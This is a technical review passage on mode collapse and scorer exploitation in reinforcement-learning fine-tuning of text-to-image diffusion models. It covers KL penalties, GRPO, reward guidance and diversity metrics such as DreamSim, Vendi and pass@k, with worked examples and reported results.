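Training with no restraint maximises the average score. For one prompt, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the generator makes image $x$. Suppose the best possible image scores 0.91, and the generator spends a tenth of its output on another image that scores 0.90. If it made the best image in those cases too, the average would rise by 0.001. The same is true of every image that scores below the best, so the average reaches its maximum only when the generator makes nothing else:

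$$p^\star(x)=\delta(x-x^\star),\qquad x^\star=\arg\max_x r(x)$$

Here $\delta$ is a distribution with all its probability on one point. Jena and colleagues prove the result with a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$, which enforces the rule that probabilities sum to one. They then maximise $\int p(x)\,[r(x)-\mu]\,dx+\mu$. Any image with $r(x)<\mu$ should get zero probability, and any image with $r(x)>\mu$ would get an unlimited amount, which would break the rule. So $\mu$ must equal the highest score, and only images with that score can keep any probability.

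The proof holds even if the score has no errors. Variety is a property of a set of pictures, but $r$ rates each picture on its own, so even a perfect $r$ can't measure whether one picture repeats another.

The lemma assumes that training can produce any distribution of images, which is impossible for a network with a fixed number of weights. This may matter little in practice, since Jena and colleagues saw severe collapse even with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The lemma also assumes that there is one best image. If several images tie for the top score, any mixture of them is optimal, and so is producing only one, because variety among them neither raises nor lowers the score.

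Jena and colleagues assume that no whole region of pictures shares the top score. This is reasonable for a preference scorer, which will almost never give two different pictures exactly the same number, but wrong for a rule such as GenEval, which gives full marks to every picture with the right objects in the right places.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the diagnosis to reinforcement learning in general. It argues that maximising the average reward causes collapse, which it says researchers usually blame on too little exploration or too weak a penalty. On this view, a KL penalty only counteracts the effect, so its strength needs careful tuning.

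### What a KL penalty changes

With the penalty, the objective for one prompt is

$$J(p)=\mathbb E_p[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathbb E_p\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right]$$

The second average is the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model, and $\beta$ sets how much the divergence costs. Both terms are averages over the tuned model's images, so they combine into one:

$$J(p)=-\beta\,\mathbb E_p\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right]$$

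The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't sum to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z$, gives

$$p^\star(x)=\frac1Z\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^\star)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $p$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is largest at $p=p^\star$. The best distribution is therefore the base distribution with each image's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the whole rescaled. For any two images $Z$ cancels:

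$$\frac{p^\star(x_1)}{p^\star(x_2)}=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x_1)}{p_{\text{base}}(x_2)}\;e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

Suppose a base model given the prompt "a lighthouse" generates sunset and daylight scenes equally often, and the scorer gives every sunset scene 1.0 and every daylight scene 0.8.

| $\beta$ | Sunsets per daylight scene, $e^{0.2/\beta}$ | Share of sunsets | One daylight scene in every |
|---|---|---|---|
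| 1 | 1.22 | 55% | 2.2 images |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 88% | 8.4 images |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 22,027 images |

In the choice model that preference scorers learn from, a score gap of 0.2 means that people pick the sunset 55% of the time. At $\beta=1$, the generator produces sunsets at that same rate. At $\beta=0.02$, the scorer is still exactly right about people's choices, but the generator almost never produces the other kind of picture, which people prefer 45% of the time.

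The exponential factor is never zero, which is why *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on scorers for steps of reasoning, claims that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows that every output the base model can produce keeps some probability. The daylight scenes do too, but a user would have to generate thousands of lighthouses to find one. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the formula leads back to the single image. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives that limit for image generators, assuming that there is one best image and that the base model can produce it.

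Whether a given $\beta$ is small depends on the scale of the scorer. HPSv2's scores for the two handbag pictures described earlier differed by 0.063, while the average PickScore of Apple's system rose by 0.6 in its last stage of training. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 0.063 multiplies the odds by 1.9 and a gap of 0.6 multiplies them by about 400. A developer who swaps one scorer for the other without adjusting $\beta$ therefore changes the target distribution greatly.

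If two images score the same, the exponential factor is 1, so their ratio stays the same as in the base model for any $\beta$. If the base model produces fifteen daylight scenes for every sunset and they all score equally, the ratio is still fifteen to one at the optimum. Without a penalty, tied images could occur in any proportion, but even a tiny penalty selects the base model's proportions. It can't make a rare kind of good picture more common relative to other pictures with the same score.

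### "Designed to mode collapse"

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use these ratios to argue that collapse can result from successful training. Under common settings, even perfect optimisation with unlimited computing power would not make all the high-scoring outputs likely. With a score gap of 0.1 between two outputs and $\beta=0.001$, a value they describe as commonly used, the better output becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If two outputs score the same but one is much more likely under the base model, it remains more likely by the same factor after perfect optimisation.

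Two kinds of output with different scores and different base probabilities come out equally likely at exactly one setting:

$$\beta=\frac{r_2-r_1}{\log p_{\text{base}}(x_1)-\log p_{\text{base}}(x_2)}$$

In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the base model is 6.7 times as likely to produce one output as another, but the first scores 0.75 and the second scores 1.0. The two become equally likely at $\beta\approx0.13$, with the first dominating at higher values and the second at lower ones. With a third kind of output, usually no $\beta$ would balance all three.

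A popular idea is to reverse the KL divergence, so that it averages over the base model's outputs instead of the tuned model's. Textbooks describe the usual direction as seeking out one peak of a distribution and the reversed direction as covering them all. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition comes from fitting simple shapes, such as a single bell curve, and doesn't carry over to flexible models trained on a reward. The reversed penalty has its own optimum,

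$$p^\star_{\text{rev}}(x)=\frac{\beta\,p_{\text{base}}(x)}{\Lambda-r(x)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest score, chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. In the lighthouse example this gives sunsets 81% at $\beta=0.1$ and 95% at $\beta=0.02$. That is a good deal gentler than the usual penalty, but the drift is in the same direction, and equal scores again leave the base proportions alone.

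In their simplest experiment, they asked a language model with 3 billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer equally, as long as the format was correct. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The formula explains only part of this, because with equal rewards the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. One possible explanation for the rest is that later updates reinforced chance imbalances in early batches.

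The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, called MARA, changes the scores. It picks a threshold $\tau$ for a good output and a reference output $z$ above the threshold, and replaces the score of every other good output $y$ with

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\log p_{\text{base}}(z)-\log p_{\text{base}}(y)\big)$$

Putting this into the formula for the optimum cancels $p_{\text{base}}(y)$, so all good outputs become equally likely. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs then gave both answers about equally often. On open-ended questions, MARA produced 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, while GRPO and the base model both produced 4.0. A measure of diversity based on meaning did not improve. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, with broadly similar diversity.

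None of these experiments involved images, and using MARA on text-to-image models raises two problems. MARA needs the base model's probability for a finished output, which nobody can compute exactly for a diffusion model. It also raises the reward of high-scoring outputs that the base model is unlikely to produce. If the scorer is a network that makes its worst errors on unusual pictures, MARA could promote pictures that score well without being good.

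### Is the scorer or the objective to blame?

Clark and colleagues blamed the scorer for the collapse they saw when training on the aesthetic predictor, writing that reward hacking "points to deficiencies in existing rewards". One fix they tried was dropout, which switches off a random part of the predictor each time it scores an image. The generator collapsed even at a dropout rate of 95%.

Jena and colleagues blame the objective, and they can explain why dropout failed. Let $u$ stand for the random choice of what to switch off. Since $u$ has nothing to do with the image, the average score is

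$$\mathbb E_{x,u}\big[r_u(x)\big]=\mathbb E_x\big[\tilde r(x)\big],\qquad \tilde r(x)=\mathbb E_u\big[r_u(x)\big]$$

which is the original problem with a new scorer $\tilde r$. The new scorer has its own best image, and the generator collapses to that one instead.

Jena and colleagues are right on the narrow question. No repair to a scorer that rates images one by one can make it reward variety. A repair that produced exact ties would permit variety but still not favour it. Another experiment by Clark and colleagues supports this. They added a term to the objective that measured how much the images in a batch differed. When this term had a large weight, the images became more varied, which blurring the scorer had not achieved, but their aesthetic scores fell and they looked overly stylised.

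But the scorer still determines which image wins, and its accuracy determines whether people would prefer that image too. It also sets the gaps between scores, which determine how much variety survives under a KL penalty. If people like sunsets and daylight scenes equally but the scorer overrates orange light, the scorer causes the resulting loss of variety, and a more accurate one would prevent it. Clark and colleagues also described the aim more broadly than Jena and colleagues allow, as finding gaps between the behaviour people want and the behaviour the reward captures. Anyone who wants varied pictures can fairly call a reward deficient if it leaves variety out. On that reading, much of the disagreement is about whether "the reward" means the scorer or everything that training maximises.

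The dispute is harder to follow because "reward hacking" is used with three meanings. Readers may know the term from the speckled noise and misspelt turtles of DDPO, where the generator fools its scorer. Jena and colleagues define it as the model "only producing a very small subset of samples". Their lemma, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", holds even for a scorer that cannot be fooled, so it does not prove that every tuned generator must end up fooling its scorer. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) uses the term for a third problem, in which the model gets a high score by departing from the distribution the base model learned.

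Confusing reward hacking with mode collapse matters in practice because the two need different tests. A held-out scorer rates pictures one at a time, so a generator that makes the same excellent picture every time will pass. A measure of variety can't detect reward hacking, because noise patterns that exploit the scorer can still differ widely from one another. When a paper reports that a method "reduces reward hacking", the reader has to check which of the two it measured.

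### What GRPO adds

The formulas so far describe the end result of perfect optimisation. GRPO takes a limited number of steps with about 24 images at a time, which adds effects that these formulas leave out.

Zhang and Liu start with how noise is set. A language model computes the probability of each possible next word, so training can spread those probabilities more widely when that raises the reward. In Flow-GRPO, the network sets only the mean of each denoising step, and the amount of noise and the distribution of seeds are fixed. The generator therefore can't learn to search more widely on a prompt when every image in a group fails. Groups like this are common for hard prompts. If 5% of a model's images get the layout right, about 29% of groups of 24 contain no correct layout, and the model learns nothing about layout from such a group if the score gives no partial credit for it.

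Training can, however, change which image each seed leads to. The update makes the path to a rewarded picture more probable by bending the velocity field towards it. The network responds smoothly to its input, so the paths from nearby seeds bend the same way and end at the same picture. In the limit, every seed would lead to one of the group's best images, as if best-of-24 selection had been built into the weights. Zhang and Liu offer this as a hypothesis. One of its testable predictions is that variety should fall wherever the success rate rises (the next section gives measurements).

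This folding of seeds would explain losses of variety that the single-image lemma doesn't require. Different images can tie for GenEval's top score, so a varied generator would also be optimal. Yet the Flow-GRPO model trained on GenEval without a KL penalty draws "a purple bear" in one pale style. Perhaps the object detector recognises pale bears more reliably. Otherwise, the first few successful images probably happened to have this style, and training reinforced it because an update reinforces everything that went into generating an image, including what didn't affect its score.

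GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. Dividing the scores by $s$ while leaving $\beta$ alone has the same effect on the target as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. In the two groups of four discussed earlier, $s$ differs by a factor of 100, so the group with nearly equal scores trains as if its penalty were 100 times weaker than the other group's. Without the division, the formula would preserve the most variety when scores are nearly equal, but the division removes much of that effect.

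Liu, Li and colleagues point to another weakness of the penalty in practice. Its gradient, like that of the score, is an average over images that the current model generates. Once the model has stopped making daylight scenes, the sample contains none for the penalty to make more likely again. A training run can therefore remain stuck with one kind of picture even if the optimum contains both.

### Guidance at generation time

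Reward guidance aims for the same distribution without any training. It nudges the half-finished image towards a higher score at each denoising step. The target, called the tilted distribution, is proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that common forms of reward guidance do not produce this distribution.

Exact guidance would need the quantity

$$h(x_t)=\mathbb E\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

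an average over every finished image $x_0$ that could still come from the half-finished image $x_t$. The nudge follows the gradient of $\log h$. Computing that average is out of reach, so practitioners estimate it from a few possible endings, sometimes just one. With one ending the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and guidance simply climbs the score of a single guess, ignoring all the other ways the image might have turned out.

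Dandapanthula and Boffi solve a simple case in which the base distribution is a bell curve with variance $v$ and the score falls with the squared distance from a target point. The tilted distribution has variance $v/(1+2v/\beta)$, but guidance from one ending gives $v\,e^{-2v/\beta}$. When $v=\beta$, the tilted distribution keeps 33% of the original variance and guidance keeps 14%. When $v=3\beta$, they keep 14% and 0.25%. When $v$ is above roughly $0.85\beta$, the average guided output also overshoots the target point. Using more endings helps very little, because the distance they can move the result away from the one-ending case grows at most with $\sqrt{\log k}$ for $k$ endings. Doubling the limit that applies to 8 endings would take 4,096 endings.

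The error runs in the opposite direction between separate kinds of image. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider two well-separated, equally likely groups and a score that is constant within each group but higher in one. If the gap were large, the tilted distribution would strongly favour the higher-scoring group. But guidance from any finite number of endings leaves the split at 50:50, because the score has no slope to follow within either group. If lighthouses were scored this way, guidance at $\beta=0.1$ would still produce half daylight scenes instead of the 12% in the table. Real scorers do have slopes, so guidance should fail less completely with them.

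Both errors can be partly corrected with little extra computation. Weakening the guidance at the noisy early steps and restoring it towards the end gives the right answer for a round bell curve with no extra computation, although the developer has to tune the schedule for real images. Applying best-of-$n$ to guided images picks the better of the two groups with probability $1-2^{-n}$, or 94% for four images. Dandapanthula and Boffi report that the theory also applies to FLUX.1 guided by ImageReward.

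## How much variety is lost in practice?

Developers stop training well short of the optimum, so the formulas for the optimum can't predict how much variety a real run will lose. Developers have to measure it in generated images. The common measures capture different aspects of variety, and each misses some.

### Putting a number on variety

Most papers report an average pairwise distance. A developer generates $n$ images from one prompt with different seeds and passes each through a trained network that turns it into a vector of features. If the vectors $f_i$ have length 1, the average cosine distance over all pairs is

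$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-f_i\cdot f_j\big)$$

A toy network with two features might place three lighthouse images at (1, 0) for a sunset, (0.96, 0.28) for another sunset and (0.6, 0.8) for a daylight scene. The cosine distance between the two sunsets is 0.04, and the daylight scene is 0.40 from the first sunset and 0.20 from the second. The average distance is 0.64/3, or about 0.21. If training replaced the daylight scene with a copy of the first sunset, the average would drop to about 0.03.

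The result depends on the network. CLIP may place two pictures close together if one caption fits both, even when the pose or background differs. DINOv2 learned from images without captions. DreamSim combines CLIP and DINO features and adds training on people's judgements of which images look alike. Each network has its own scale, so a distance of 0.24 in one can't be compared with 0.24 in another. Distance also doesn't measure image quality, and Liu, Li and colleagues warn that noisy or poor images can inflate a diversity measure.

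An average also hides how the images group. Suppose a set of four contains two pictures, each made twice, and the two pictures are 0.4 apart. The average distance is 0.27. Four different pictures, each 0.27 from every other, have the same average. The Vendi score separates these cases. It starts from the table of similarities between all $n$ images, divides it by $n$, and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which sum to 1:

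$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

Identical images give a score of 1, and $n$ images with no similarity give $n$, so the score is an effective number of different images. With similarity defined as one minus the distance, the set of two duplicated pictures scores 1.6 and the set of four different ones scores 2.1. The score can depend on the number of images, so only sets of equal size are comparable.

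FID needs a reference set, which in work on collapse is usually a batch of images from the base model. If each image had a single feature, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over a set, FID would be

$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

FID can be the same for a model that has lost variety and one that hasn't. If the original spread is 1, a tuned model that halves it has an FID of 0.25, and so does one that keeps the spread but shifts every image by 0.5, say towards warmer colours. Jena and colleagues proposed a spectral distance that compares only the spread, so a shift of the whole distribution doesn't affect it. But two sets of images can have equal spread and different content, so a generator that stopped making daylight scenes but drew its sunsets in more styles could still score well.

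Recall, another reference measure, is roughly the share of base-model images that have a close neighbour among the tuned model's images. Like FID, it worsens when the images change, even if they remain as varied. Liu, Li and colleagues tested CADS, a sampling method that adds noise to the encoded prompt to get more varied pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CADS raised the DreamSim distance from 0.65 to 0.69, yet its recall was only 0.70, against 1.00 for the base model compared with itself.

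### A third less variety, even with a penalty

Flow-GRPO training with a KL penalty raised the published GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. Zhang and Liu compared that model with the base model, using the same eight seeds for each of 200 prompts. The average DINOv2 distance between images of the same prompt fell from 0.36 to 0.24. It fell for every GenEval skill, by about a fifth for single objects and by more than two fifths for spatial relations.

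Part of such a fall could be welcome, because a generator can get a prompt wrong in many ways and removing those mistakes also reduces variety. To check this, Zhang and Liu repeated the measurement on correct images only, using the 127 prompts for which each model had at least three correct images. The distance still fell from 0.34 to 0.24, a drop of 29%, compared with 33% when incorrect images were included. Removing mistakes therefore explains little of the loss. For counting prompts, the distance among correct images fell by 42%.

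Spatial relations are harder to judge because the base model gets them right so rarely that only seven prompts qualified. Variety fell 31% on those seven, compared with 43% over all relation images, so some of the overall loss probably occurred because there were fewer failed images.

### Sharpening and unlocking

If training only folds many seeds onto a few good images, as Zhang and Liu suggest, the base model should already be able to make those images. They tested this with pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ images is correct. From $n$ images of which $m$ are correct, the estimate is

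$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 4 of 32 images are correct, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 70%.

The evaluation used 32 generated images for each of the 553 official GenEval prompts, none of which Flow-GRPO had used in training. An image counted as correct only if it contained exactly the requested number of each object. The official rule mostly tolerates extra objects, so the scores from this evaluation, 0.51 for the base model and 0.91 for the tuned one, are lower than the published ones.

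A gain counts as *sharpening* if 32 or fewer base-model images can match one tuned image and pass@32 rises by no more than 0.02, meaning that training has mostly made existing successes more frequent. It counts as *unlocking* if even 32 base-model images can't match one tuned image. Any other gain is *mixed*.

| Skill | Base pass@1 | Base pass@32 | Tuned pass@1 | Tuned pass@32 | Base images needed to match one tuned image | Type of gain |
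|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4 | sharpening |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 | sharpening |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 8 | sharpening |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5 | sharpening |
| Two objects, each with its own colour | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 8 | mixed |
| Spatial relations | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 | more than 128 | unlocking |

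The base model solved 347 of the 353 prompts in the four sharpened skills at least once, so unlocking was possible on only the other six.

The main evidence that training can unlock prompts beyond the base model's reach comes from 31 relation prompts that the base model never solved in 32 attempts. The tuned model solved them 93% of the time, about as often as the relation prompts that the base model could already solve. On the other five skills, prompts that the base model never solved had an average success rate of 31% after training, compared with 97% for those it had solved more than half the time.

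Zhang and Liu also checked what went wrong on the 31 prompts. Across 128 attempts at each prompt, the base model drew both objects in a total of 1,114 images but arranged them as asked in only 5% of those. When asked for "a dog right of a tie", it usually drew a dog wearing a tie. The tuned model arranged the objects correctly in 98% of the images that contained both, but it drew them apart on a plain background, with nearly the same composition for every seed.

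For the other five skills, generating eight base-model images and using the detector to pick a correct one recovers 90% of the gain. The selected images should also stay varied, since correct base-model images were still 0.34 apart on average. On spatial relations, the same procedure recovers only 41% of the gain.

A second Flow-GRPO model, trained to render text, shows both kinds of gain. Of 42 strings that the base model never spelled correctly in 32 attempts, the tuned model spelled 37 at least once, but 84% of the improvement came on strings that the base model could already spell. In Zhang and Liu's small training run on relations, sharpening came first. After 26,000 images, the gain was only as large as that from one or two extra draws from the base model. After 78,000, the model solved formerly impossible prompts 45% of the time if both objects had appeared in this training run, but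 only 11 to 14% of the time if one or both had not. They did this run only once, so the order may not be general.

The same object detector supplied the training reward and scored the results, with no human judges, so its mistakes affect all these success rates. Pass@$k$ also can't replace a measure of variety, because a generator that made the same correct picture for a prompt whatever the seed would score 1. Over all prompts, pass@32 rose from 0.92 to 0.99 while the images became a third more alike.

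### The model trained without the penalty

Another released Flow-GRPO model was trained on GenEval without a KL penalty. Its average score on the strict rule is 0.92, against 0.91 for the model trained with the penalty, but its pictures are visibly more alike. Zhang and Liu found the same pale background in every image and nearly identical compositions across seeds for a given prompt. They didn't measure distances for this model, so their data don't show how much further its variety fell.

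The similar averages also conceal large changes on individual prompts:

| Prompt | Base model, correct out of 32 | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| a purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| a brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| a cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| a white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| a red umbrella and a blue couch | 24 | 31 | 9 |

The model trained without the penalty fell more than 10 percentage points below the base model's success rate on ten prompts, compared with one prompt for the model trained with it. Near-identical compositions make such swings more likely because if one seed gets the cow and the horse wrong, for example, most of the others will too. The gains also need checking, since the model got "a brown orange" past the detector by drawing a dried slice.

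The usual measurements are distances between images of the same prompt, which would not reveal that pictures of bears, sandwiches and umbrellas all share a pale background. A developer has to compare images across prompts to find this.

### Losses under preference scorers

Models tuned on preference scorers without a KL penalty seem to lose more variety than the GenEval model trained with one. Liu, Li and colleagues measured the loss as the starting point for DRIFT, their method for preserving variety. They generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts from the base models and from models tuned with DDPO or GRPO.

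| Model and training | DreamSim distance | CLIP distance | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, base | 0.75 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 79.0 |
| DDPO on PickScore | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 39.2 |
| GRPO on PickScore | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 36.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, base | 0.65 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 72.7 |
| GRPO on PickScore | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 36.2 |
| GRPO on HPSv2 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 33.8 |

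On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GRPO on PickScore cut the DreamSim distance by 42%, the CLIP distance by 54% and the Vendi score by half. Recall fell by 93%, but as the CADS result shows, some of that drop could be a change of style. On the older model, DDPO reduced variety about as much as GRPO, so the loss isn't specific to methods that compare images in groups. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Training on HPSv2 preserved more variety than training on PickScore by CLIP distance, but less by Vendi score.

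The Vendi scores must pool images from different prompts, since 40 images of one prompt can't score above 40. So they mix variety within prompts with variety between them. A generator that made a single picture for each of the 40 prompts could in principle reach 40, which is more than GRPO reached with 1,600 images. Still, GRPO's images of the same prompt weren't all copies, because the DreamSim distances between them were well above zero.

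In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) also trained Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, as a baseline for testing a remedy. After training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had a DreamSim distance of 0.13 with PickScore and 0.16 with HPSv3, and FLUX.1-dev had a distance of 0.14 with PickScore. They plot the decline over training but give no base-model figure alongside these numbers, so the percentage lost is unclear.

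Their model, at 0.13, did not necessarily collapse three times as badly as the one at 0.38, because the two numbers may use different distance measures. Liu, Li and colleagues use squared straight-line distance, which is exactly twice the cosine distance for vectors of length 1. If Liu, Huang and colleagues used cosine distance, as DreamSim users often do, the difference in scale explains a good part of the gap. Different prompts and training lengths could explain the rest. Their pictures are easier to interpret than the numbers. For "a photo of a beautiful young woman, cute", the tuned model drew nearly the same expression from nearly the same angle each time.

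### Higher scores with more variety

These results could suggest a fixed exchange rate between score and variety, but the training method matters too. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, compared PPO, the clipped policy-gradient method behind DDPO, with their own variant, LOOP. LOOP generates $K$ images for each prompt and rates each against the average of the others:

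$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

In LOOP, an image's advantage equals $K/(K-1)$ times the difference between its score and the average score of its group of $K$ images. LOOP is therefore close to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, so nearly equal scores produce only small updates. LOOP has no KL penalty.

One experiment tuned Stable Diffusion 2 for aesthetic scores and measured CLIP distances between images from the same prompt, using prompts for a hippopotamus, an octopus, a snail and a cheetah. PPO's images were the most alike on all four prompts. LOOP with four images per prompt got the highest scores and kept high variety, and increasing the number of images per prompt improved both scores and variety.

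Gupta and colleagues suggest that comparing several images at once rewards improvements in different kinds of picture instead of amplifying one dominant kind. A simpler explanation is that LOOP with $K=4$ generates four times as many images per prompt, which gives it steadier estimates. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also compares only tuned models, so it ranks the methods without showing how much variety either of them lost. Gupta and colleagues compared LOOP with GRPO only on the aesthetic score.

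### When is less variety a loss?

When prompted for a cup to the left of an umbrella, the base model produced a correct image in 4 of 128 attempts and the Flow-GRPO model in all 32. Few users would give up that reliability for more varied images that are mostly wrong, even if the correct ones now share a layout.

Open-ended prompts are different because users want different things from the same words. Suppose 55% of the people who type "a lighthouse" hope for a sunset and 45% for daylight. A generator that makes only sunsets satisfies 55% of them, however many images they request. One that makes both kinds equally often satisfies 50% with a single image but 94% with four, since only one user in sixteen gets four of the wrong kind. Collapse therefore slightly helps an application that shows one image, but it seriously harms one that offers a choice. Liu, Huang and colleagues name digital art,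 advertising and game design as fields that depend on having that choice.

Some users want repetition, such as the same lighthouse again tomorrow, and a varied generator can provide it if they reuse the seed. Users who want variety can't get it from a collapsed generator by changing the seed, because new seeds produce the same picture, and rewording the prompt helps only those who already know what is missing from the images.

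## What is gained by keeping the model close to its starting point?

Before tuning, a generator produces varied images and has not been trained to exploit a scorer's errors. An obvious remedy for both reward hacking and lost variety is therefore to limit how far the tuned model can move from the base model. Developers can do this during training or by mixing the two models when generating images. Either method usually lowers the score somewhat or takes more computation.

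### Computing the KL penalty

Since the probability of a finished image is out of reach, developers compute the KL divergence one denoising step at a time. Both models draw from a Gaussian with the same noise level $\sigma_t$, so only the distance between their means matters:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t=\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\mu_{\text{base}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

At each step, the program runs both networks on the same half-finished image, compares their predictions and adds the result to a running total. Jena and colleagues use the squared difference between the two networks' noise predictions and absorb the other factors into the penalty's strength, $\lambda$.

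The total is never smaller than the divergence between the finished images, but it can be larger. Two models may produce the same range of images through different intermediate steps, and the penalty then includes a difference that no user could notice. The earlier formula for the penalised optimum assumes a penalty on finished images, so it describes this kind of training only approximately.

### Why the strength needs retuning

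Jena and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL with DRaFT at eight values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 50. Stable Diffusion XL made high-quality pictures at $\lambda=10$, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at values that high and did best at 0.1. A very strong penalty should return the base model, so the breakdown probably came from unstable training rather than from the objective itself.

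Each value needs its own training run of four hours on eight H100 processors, or 32 GPU-hours. Testing all eight values on both generators with both scorers, PickScore and HPSv2, takes 1,024 GPU-hours.

The training noise matters too. In the simplified form that Liu and colleagues give in their survey of GRPO, one step of a flow model has mean $v_\theta\Delta t$ and variance $\sigma^2\Delta t$, which makes the penalty

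$$\mathrm{KL}_t=\frac{\Delta t}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{base}}\rVert^2$$

Halving the noise $\sigma$ therefore quadruples the penalty for the same change in the network. The penalty also depends on whether a developer sums or averages over the entries of the image. If the means differ by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation at every entry, the average penalty is 0.005 per entry, but the sum over 65,536 entries is 328. *dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), for example, bases its penalty on an average over the 576 tokens that make up each image. The same value of $\beta$, such as 0.01, may so restrain the model much less in one paper than in another.

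### Does the penalty prevent hacking or delay it?

With equal training time, a penalty clearly helps. *GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without a penalty, the GenEval score reached 0.94, but the score from HPSv3, a held-out scorer, fell from 9.70 to 6.91. With a penalty weight of $\beta=0.01$, the HPSv3 score rose to 10.17, but GenEval reached only 0.81. The penalised model may have hacked less only because it had learned less. Testing this requires comparing models at the same training score.

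Wan and colleagues trained FUDOKI, a flow model that builds images from discrete tokens, on GenEval with the penalty ($\beta=0.01$) and without it. Both versions reached 0.93 after 3,300 steps, and the penalised one did significantly better on most of the other scorers. There was little hacking for the penalty to reduce, however, since even the unpenalised model had improved on five held-out measures and lost only slightly on the aesthetic score.

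Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their models learned to leave out backgrounds when trained on GenEval, and to repeat favoured styles and colours when trained on preference scorers. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but the hacking looked similar once runs with and without it reached comparable rewards. They based this on the pictures themselves, whereas Wan and colleagues compared scores.

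Results from He and colleagues with another training method, DiffusionNFT, partly support both sides. This method adjusts the velocity field directly and doesn't need the probability of each step. The diversity column in the table shows the DINOv3 distance between images generated from the same prompt.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Steps | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
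| Base model | – | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 21.85 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| Penalty, $\beta=0.04$ | 400 | 0.72 | 22.54 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| Penalty, $\beta=0.04$ | 1,200 | 0.90 | 21.96 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

At nearly the same GenEval score, the penalised model scored far higher on HPSv3 than the unpenalised one, as Wan and colleagues would expect. But its PickScore and HPSv3 both fell between steps 400 and 1,200, so the penalty seems to have delayed the decline rather than prevented it. The penalty did very little to preserve variety, which fell by 37% with it and 46% without it. Nearly all of the 37% loss had occurred by step 400. Preference scorers could therefore rate the penalised model higher while a person looking at several pictures from each model saw the same repetition in both.

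Both findings could also hold for a mathematical reason. Of all distributions with the same average score, the penalised optimum is the closest to the base model. A perfectly trained penalised model therefore makes only changes that help the score, but it keeps every exploit needed to reach that score. For example, the penalty would remove blank backgrounds that merely happened to accompany the first successes, but not those that make objects easier for the detector to find. The Flow-GRPO models trained with and without a penalty partly fit this account. Their GenEval scores were almost equal, and both used plain backgrounds when drawing spatial relations, but only the unpenalised model put the same pale background behind everything.

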